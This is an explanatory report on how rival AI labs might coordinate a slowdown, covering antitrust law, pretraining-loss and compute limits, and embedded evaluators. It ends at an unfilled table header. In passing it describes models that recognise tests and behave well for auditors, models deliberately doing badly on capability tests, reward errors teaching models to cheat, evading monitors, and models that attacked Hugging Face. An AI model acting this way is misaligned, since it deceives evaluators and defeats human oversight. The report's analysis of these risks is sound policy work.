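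Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example. On its face, a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might refuse to hear evidence that it made anyone safer.

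Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for taking part in a banned agreement.

US and European authorities have pursued companies for agreeing to slow technology down. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment to reduce air pollution. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

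The carmakers' delays harmed public health, whereas a slowdown in AI is supposed to protect people. But courts distrust companies' explanations of why they stopped competing. The case is still encouraging for milder forms of coordination, because the Commission told the carmakers they could lawfully agree on matters such as a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

### Does safety count as a defence?

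In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so an industry could not ask judges for an exception on the grounds that competition was dangerous.

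A company could argue instead that safety work improves its products, which benefits competition. A bank worried about unreliable AI agents might buy one if the companies selling them had agreed on a good test. This argument could justify a common testing standard but not a pause, because the companies' case for a pause is that competing to build better models is too dangerous.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Anyone who wins damages under US antitrust law receives three times their loss. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $20, for example, the companies would owe $600 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government thinks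 the agreement is harmless.

EU law gives companies slightly more room to justify an agreement that restricts competition. Such an agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count some benefits to society at large, provided that the affected customers substantially share in them. AI companies might meet that condition, because people who pay for a chatbot would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The companies would still need convincing evidence that the danger was real and that they couldn't deal with it by less restrictive means.

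### Ways to lower the legal risk

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter companies even from beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Both can be right, since Miller is describing collective safety work and Felstead's greatest concern is a pause.

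The most familiar route is a standards body, where engineers from many companies agree on how to test a product and publish the method for anyone to use. A 2004 US law requires courts in antitrust cases to judge these bodies' work on standards under the rule of reason, and spares bodies that notify the government from triple damages. But companies can abuse standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters to keep plastic pipes out of its code. Frontier companies could similarly shut out open-weight models by writing a safety test that only a closed model can pass.

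Companies can also ask the authorities about a plan in advance. The Justice Department uses business review letters to say whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. In 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests about the COVID-19 pandemic within seven days, so they can move quickly. They have also opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like the agencies to explain in the guidelines when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. But neither a letter nor a guideline stops customers or states from suing.

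Only legislation can reliably do that. Congress could exempt a particular kind of coordination, as it did in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI labs that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Jordan Mills, 2026), but it would not cover a pause. Congress could also require companies to stop at a certain level of capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with anyone, but also the least likely to happen soon.

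| Route | Prevents private lawsuits? | Could it cover a limit on training? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | No, but can reduce damages | Probably not |
| Guidance or a letter from the authorities | No | Partly, by making federal action less likely |
| Exemption by statute | Yes, for the conduct it covers | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |
| Binding government order | Yes, if companies only do what it requires | Yes |

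Companies need no exemption to ask the government for any of this, because US law protects competitors who petition it jointly, even for a rule that would restrict competition. The staff and companies behind *Pacing the Frontier* could therefore lawfully ask for tools to slow AI development, although an agreement between rival companies to slow down might be illegal.

US authorities have so far been unsympathetic to an exemption. On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.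 Law360 reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay mentioned only a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. European authorities do not appear to have said anything similar publicly about a joint slowdown.

Some people who favour stricter control of AI oppose an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum what the law should do. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One warned that companies have a long history of setting anticompetitive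 standards in the name of safety. The experts' arguments are useful, but they aren't a reliable measure of opinion in the field because the Chamber picked the experts and doesn't say how many there were.

### Two cases: sharing test results and capping training

If Alder and Birch only agreed to share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a US court would probably apply the rule of reason, because they wouldn't be promising to withhold anything from customers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about dangerous models are similar to that kind of information.

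The risk is that the results also reveal commercial information. If Alder tells Birch that its next model is due in March and is barely better than the current one, Birch learns that it can delay its own release without losing customers. Both could then slow down to protect their profits without discussing it. To avoid this, they should leave out release dates, prices and training plans, send sensitive results through an independent body, and decide separately how to respond. The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly safe in this respect, because the models were already on sale and the companies published their findings.

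Now suppose Alder and Birch agree not to train any model beyond a certain limit, such as a level of pretraining loss. This is much riskier, because the agreement itself restricts what they can develop. They could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers that more defensible than a direct pact, but a failed test at Alder would still stop work at Birch, so a court might treat the two contracts as an agreement between the companies.

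The details that would make a limit work would also make it easier to prosecute. Alder will slow down only if it is confident that Birch will too, so it wants a written commitment, regular checks and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would help prove that an illegal agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be safer in court but would give Alder less reason to trust Birch.

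Companies can be sued even if they only make separate public statements. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement, which they say could harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

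The plaintiffs rely mainly on the sequence of public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver, Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane then confirmed that the companies were already working together. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

This looks like a difficult case to win. Praising a rival's essay is not agreeing to a limit, and work on safety could mean only lawfully sharing test results. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, which would be hard given METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and it gives lawyers a reason to tell chief executives not to say publicly what they would do if a rival slowed down,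 which is the information the rival needs in an assurance game.

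## What would a shared limit measure, and who would check it?

Companies that want to slow down together need a limit they can all measure and someone to confirm that their rivals are keeping to it. The most detailed public debate began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) limits based partly on pretraining loss. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

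### How to calculate pretraining loss

Pachocki thinks modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts text well can use short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones. He therefore sees progress in prediction as key to understanding progress in AI.

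Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To measure loss, researchers take a text that the model did not see in training and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave them probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)

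This is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities. A model that was certain of every token, and always right, would score 0.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The loss is their average, 0.77. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of 0.77 gives the perplexity, about 2.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A single token with a low probability can raise the loss a lot. If the model had given the second token a probability of 1% instead of 25%, the loss would have been 1.84.

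OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main values and adds that letting a model reason step by step does not improve its score. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had reached a loss of 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the debate. The perplexities in the table assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

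| OpenAI model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look small, and loss has started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. This projection is rough because it applies a trend in released models to an unreleased one, but it suggests that companies have only months to agree on a limit if they want it in place before a model reaches Pachocki's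 range.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss caused the sudden bend in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this.

### What companies would have to achieve before crossing a limit

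Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", according to the passage reproduced by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Since lower loss is better, such a limit would be a floor, and no company could train a model that scored below it. The proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Developers agree on a measure that they can track across companies.
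2. They set a first limit and commit not to cross it.
3. They specify what they must achieve in understanding and monitoring AI before anyone goes further.
4. Once they have achieved it, they move on to the next limit and the next requirement.

His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in a model's written step-by-step reasoning. He expects today's alignment checks to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. He also wants developers to agree on how to test these more capable models, and to look for holes in the safety cases for them, before anyone uses them.

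The best argument for using loss is that nobody knows which abilities will come next. A hacking test can't reveal an unexpected talent for designing viruses, but a sharp fall in loss would be a warning to developers that something may have changed. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what models will be able to do at 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for it. This uncertainty is also a weakness, because nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent, or whether 0.72 would have been safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of loss.

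Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman quickly backed the idea, while several OpenAI researchers stressed that it was not yet a specific proposal.

Companies may find it harder to agree on the achievement than on the number. Two companies could easily disagree about whether a new monitor counts as a "successor". They would need a requirement such as catching 99% of the sabotage attempts planted by testers, without relying on the model's written reasoning. But a model that recognised the planted attempts as a test could behave well until the test was over. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies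 that took the requirement seriously would stay at the first limit for a long time, and the others would be tempted to weaken it.

### Why companies' values can't be compared

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, test their models on the same text, and each model has a total loss of 900. Alder's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.90. Birch's software splits it into 1,200 shorter tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.75. The models predicted the text equally well, but only Birch would break a rule against loss per token below 0.80.

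Davidmanheim pointed out a problem with Pachocki's proposal within hours. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. OpenAI researchers replied that this was easy to adjust for.

They were right about the tokens. If the text in the example has 4,500 characters, dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both Alder and Birch a loss of 0.20. But companies also have to use the same text, because some kinds of writing are much easier to predict than others. Anthropic's own curve, published in December, ran from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. Those values are less than a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

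Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. The test set would have to stay secret, because a model trained on its text would score too well, and a company that knew its contents could score badly on purpose by avoiding similar training material. The third party would also need to replace it regularly.

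Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, has shown that outsiders can do much of this with open-weight models. His *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses text written after all the models had finished training and corrects for their different tokens. His main result changed little whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of other material. This partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's figures, that recent models may do well on its codebase simply because developers now train them on more code. Measuring a closed model this way would require the company's cooperation or someone inside it.

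A simpler option is to compare each company only with itself. Mowshowitz argues that, at first, how one company's models change over time matters more than how they compare with a rival's. Companies could, for example, promise not to reduce their own best loss by more than 3% a year. This needs no common units, but companies that were behind would struggle to catch up. It would also penalise a company that had already delayed its training, as Anthropic did in November, because its starting point would be worse.

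### Kaplan's three objections

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its loss or explain why the measure was bad. Four days later, Kaplan did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and shared Pachocki's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The figures below come from 机器之心's report on Kaplan's article.

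| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, mainly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

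Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's public index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, or 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the closed models of the leading labs are similar, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, which might still provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The slowdown could well be smaller, because a company that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into better AI researchers than any human.

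The relationship between loss and ability can also change over time. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but broader measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. For now, nobody can reliably translate a given fall in loss into a given gain in ability.

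Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse without making its finished model worse. Near the end of pretraining, for example, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which improves its predictions. A company could change that stage and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. It could also train with a different objective, such as refining a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. The company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to lower its score on a capability index.

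Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might disagree about whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was cheating or a sincere attempt to build a better model. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could sabotage its own score on a particular test set, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

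The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards riskier training, in which they start with a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and use much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how just one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models are better at learning the general lesson from alignment training. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

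This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have been better at behaving well for the auditors. The audit also compared four models of different sizes, whereas the objection is about giving the same model more reinforcement learning. An experiment that varied only the amount of reinforcement learning would be much more informative.

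Pachocki worries about the opposite risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. He thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free is the greater danger. Each company may be right about the risks of the stage it worries about, which would be a reason to limit both stages.

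### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a general index of what the finished model can do
- tests of whether the model can evade its monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people

He also endorsed Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it to develop better AI, and evaluators could test the model during that time. With a two-week wait, the company's researchers would use their previous tools for two weeks longer after each new model, which would directly slow recursive self-improvement.

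The combination would be harder to evade than a limit on loss alone. A company that hid its pretraining progress would still have to explain a higher capability score, and one that relied on reinforcement learning could no longer escape the limit. But companies would have to negotiate more beforehand, such as whether to stop if a model has acceptable loss but fails one monitoring test and raises the capability index by 7 points. Two of Kaplan's measures are also difficult to define. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, varied widely with its method.

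### Limits on computing power

Governments have so far relied mostly on a simpler measure, the number of computing operations used to train a model. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens in its training data, and by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company knows this number before it starts training, and an inspector can check it against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

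On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed a serious problem with this threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them far fewer. Kaplan explained that better methods had improved models so quickly that training compute now indicated little about what a model could do. He thinks a developer with no other limit on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

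A fixed limit can quickly lose its meaning. For example, if methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need only 10<sup>26</sup> in two years. A regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep the same limit on ability. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>, which would give regulators about two more years at that rate.

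Computing power still matters, because companies need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning. Some researchers would therefore limit how much of it a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of limiting single training runs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work should count. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but then companies would have no reason to use their spare chips for safety research. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, which seems sensible, since safety research can also lead to more capable models.

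Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips and may use 30,000 of them for capability research. Inspectors could check how many it uses without knowing how good its models are, so this limit would be easier to enforce than a limit on loss. But Alder's researchers would still find better methods with the 30,000 chips, so the limit would slow progress without stopping it at any particular level.

Under any of these limits, progress can build up for later. Under a limit on loss, companies could keep discovering better ways to pretrain without using them. If the limit ended, or a competitor stole the discoveries, models might suddenly improve by a year's worth of progress. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would like to limit research on pretraining methods too. They still favour Pachocki's limit because even a temporary delay has value. The limit does harm overall only if the later rush does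 more harm than the extra time did good.

### Limits on what a model can do

Companies already set their own thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how they check for these abilities. They may first compare a new model with an older one they consider safe. If the new model is better at biology, they test whether it can help with the steps that usually stop amateurs, such as laboratory work. In the most realistic tests, volunteers attempt a harmless imitation of the whole task, some with the model and some without it.

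These tests measure something much closer to the danger than loss does, and companies have already promised to act on the results. But companies can run them properly only on a model that already exists, and the best ones take a lot of time and many experts. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model may refuse a question it could answer, or deliberately do badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit on automated AI research would depend on measuring those abilities.

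| What companies would limit | Can they check before training ends? | What it misses | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations in one training run | Yes | Better methods | Train more efficiently |
| Computing power for capability research | Yes | Discoveries that need few chips | Call the research safety work |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Reinforcement learning | Make loss worse without harming the final model |
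| Tested abilities | Only partly | Abilities nobody tests for | Test half-heartedly |

A sensible first agreement would probably use several of these measures. Loss and computing power would give early warning, and capability tests would be used to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a company had broken the rules. Someone has to make that decision, because every measure in the table depends on information that only the company has.

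### What embedded evaluators would see and report

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders who test only the finished model see too little. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in development, so tests just before release would have come too late. The danger also depends on how a company supervises its models and responds to alarms, which an outsider can't learn from questioning the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the idea, but the July attack supports its argument.

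To check a limit on loss, an evaluator at Alder would need to run the secret test text through each new pretrained model. The evaluator would also have to read the training code and data for signs of manipulation and compare the records of Alder's chips with the training runs Alder had declared. If the loss looked suspiciously high, the evaluator could train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appeared.

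Alder's rivals would need to know much less than the evaluator. If a public statement confirmed that every Alder model was within the limit, Birch would know it could safely keep its own promise, but not how close Alder was to the limit. Withholding that detail matters because information about a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous. If exact values were published, as in Pachocki's approach, Birch would see that it was just behind or just ahead.

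Anthropic has gone furthest in giving evaluators access. In October it began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and desks in its offices. They can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

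METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can remove sensitive details but can't veto them. For the assessment of AI research at Anthropic in November, METR had the right to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and to say whether its findings depended on that information. Readers therefore know that they haven't seen most of the best evidence. That is much better than not knowing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

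OpenAI has been more cautious. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. An agreement between the two companies would have to specify how much access evaluators get, because a company whose evaluators saw less would find it easier to cheat.

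### Who would appoint the evaluators

For now, each company chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. These are good conditions, but a company can still stop inviting an evaluator who writes a damaging report. They also don't address Karpf's worry that evaluators will later want jobs at the company.

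The companies could reduce both problems by paying into a common fund. An independent body would use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to companies for a fixed period. Alder could then not replace a strict evaluator with a friendlier one, and Birch would have more reason to believe the results. Barring evaluators from working for a company for a few years after assessing it would also help, but would make it even harder to recruit people who could earn far more at a lab. Few people are qualified for this work. METR and Apollo Research already assess or plan to assess several of the same companies, so one organisation's mistakes could affect the whole industry. These organisations would also learn secrets from several competitors, and would have to avoid sharing one company's secrets with another.

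### What a company could still hide

Evaluators with employee-like access can still miss things that employees know. Six METR staff can't follow the work of more than 5,000 people at Anthropic, and much of what employees know comes from conversations that nobody writes down. A manager who wanted to hide a problem could keep it out of the systems that evaluators can search.

A company could also rent chips elsewhere and train a model there without telling the evaluators. The evaluators would need a complete list of the company's data centres and contracts to rule this out, and even then a partner or subsidiary might do the training. Small experiments would be much easier to hide than a large pretraining run, which is a problem if better methods matter more than computing power.

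Even if the company is honest, a model may mislead the evaluators by behaving well when it recognises a test. The evaluators would then report in good faith that it was safe. Letting them regularly see how the model behaves in ordinary work would help, since it is harder to behave well all the time than during a test.

The best protection against deliberate cheating may be the company's own staff. A secret training run big enough to break a limit on loss would probably need dozens of engineers, and all of them would have to keep quiet. Many staff at the leading labs have publicly asked for a way to slow down, so at least some would be unhappy about helping their employer cheat. If they could safely tell an on-site evaluator, a company would take a large risk by trying. SB 53 might not protect an engineer who reported a breach of a voluntary limit, though, so the companies would need to write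 that protection into the agreement.

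## What do staff and companies ask of governments, and what have they got?

A voluntary limit lasts only as long as every company wants to keep it, and only a government can stop a company from abandoning it. Staff and their employers have both asked governments for rules, but often different ones. When a company lobbies, it presents its executives' position, which its engineers may not share.

### A bill that staff supported and companies opposed

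The clearest example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

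OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon help people to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could test for these dangers and take reasonable precautions. Newsom vetoed the bill three weeks later. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, and so could miss smaller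 models that were just as dangerous.

The signers were a small, self-selected group, and some had already left their companies, so the letter doesn't show what most staff thought. But signing it meant more than signing *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, because the 2024 letter backed a particular law that would have bound the signers' employers, and staff who signed at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* imposed no duties on anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

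Newsom's objection looks stronger now, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 1047 would not have covered them unless regulators had lowered the threshold, which the bill allowed from 2027.

After the veto, state lawmakers became less ambitious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their bills shifted from liability towards transparency. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill all required large developers to publish safety plans. California and New York passed theirs, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, a tiny amount for a company with billions in revenue.

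### Political spending

Company leaders have put far more money into elections than anyone spent on the SB 1047 letter. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. The network started with more than $100 million in commitments and supports one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta created its own super PACs to support state politicians friendly to AI, and by early 2026 planned to spend about $65 million.

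On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded the group.

In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total also covers privacy, child safety and other matters that have little to do with frontier AI.

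It is hard to infer a company's views from its leaders' donations, as Brockman's case shows. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future. In November 2026 he and Sam Altman called for shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. He could want strict national rules and no state ones without contradicting himself. But the RAISE Act is fairly mild, and a group that works to defeat the politician who wrote it makes other politicians less keen to propose a stricter law, in Washington or elsewhere.

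### Amodei's five principles

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed what they ask for. In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Dario Amodei still thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November he wanted a law that would let outsiders stop a company from training a model.

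Amodei (2026) set out that law in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also announced Anthropic's six-week delay. He calls the proposal "an early outline" and bases it on five principles. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table, which draws on the summary in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, compares each principle with what Anthropic does now.

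| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
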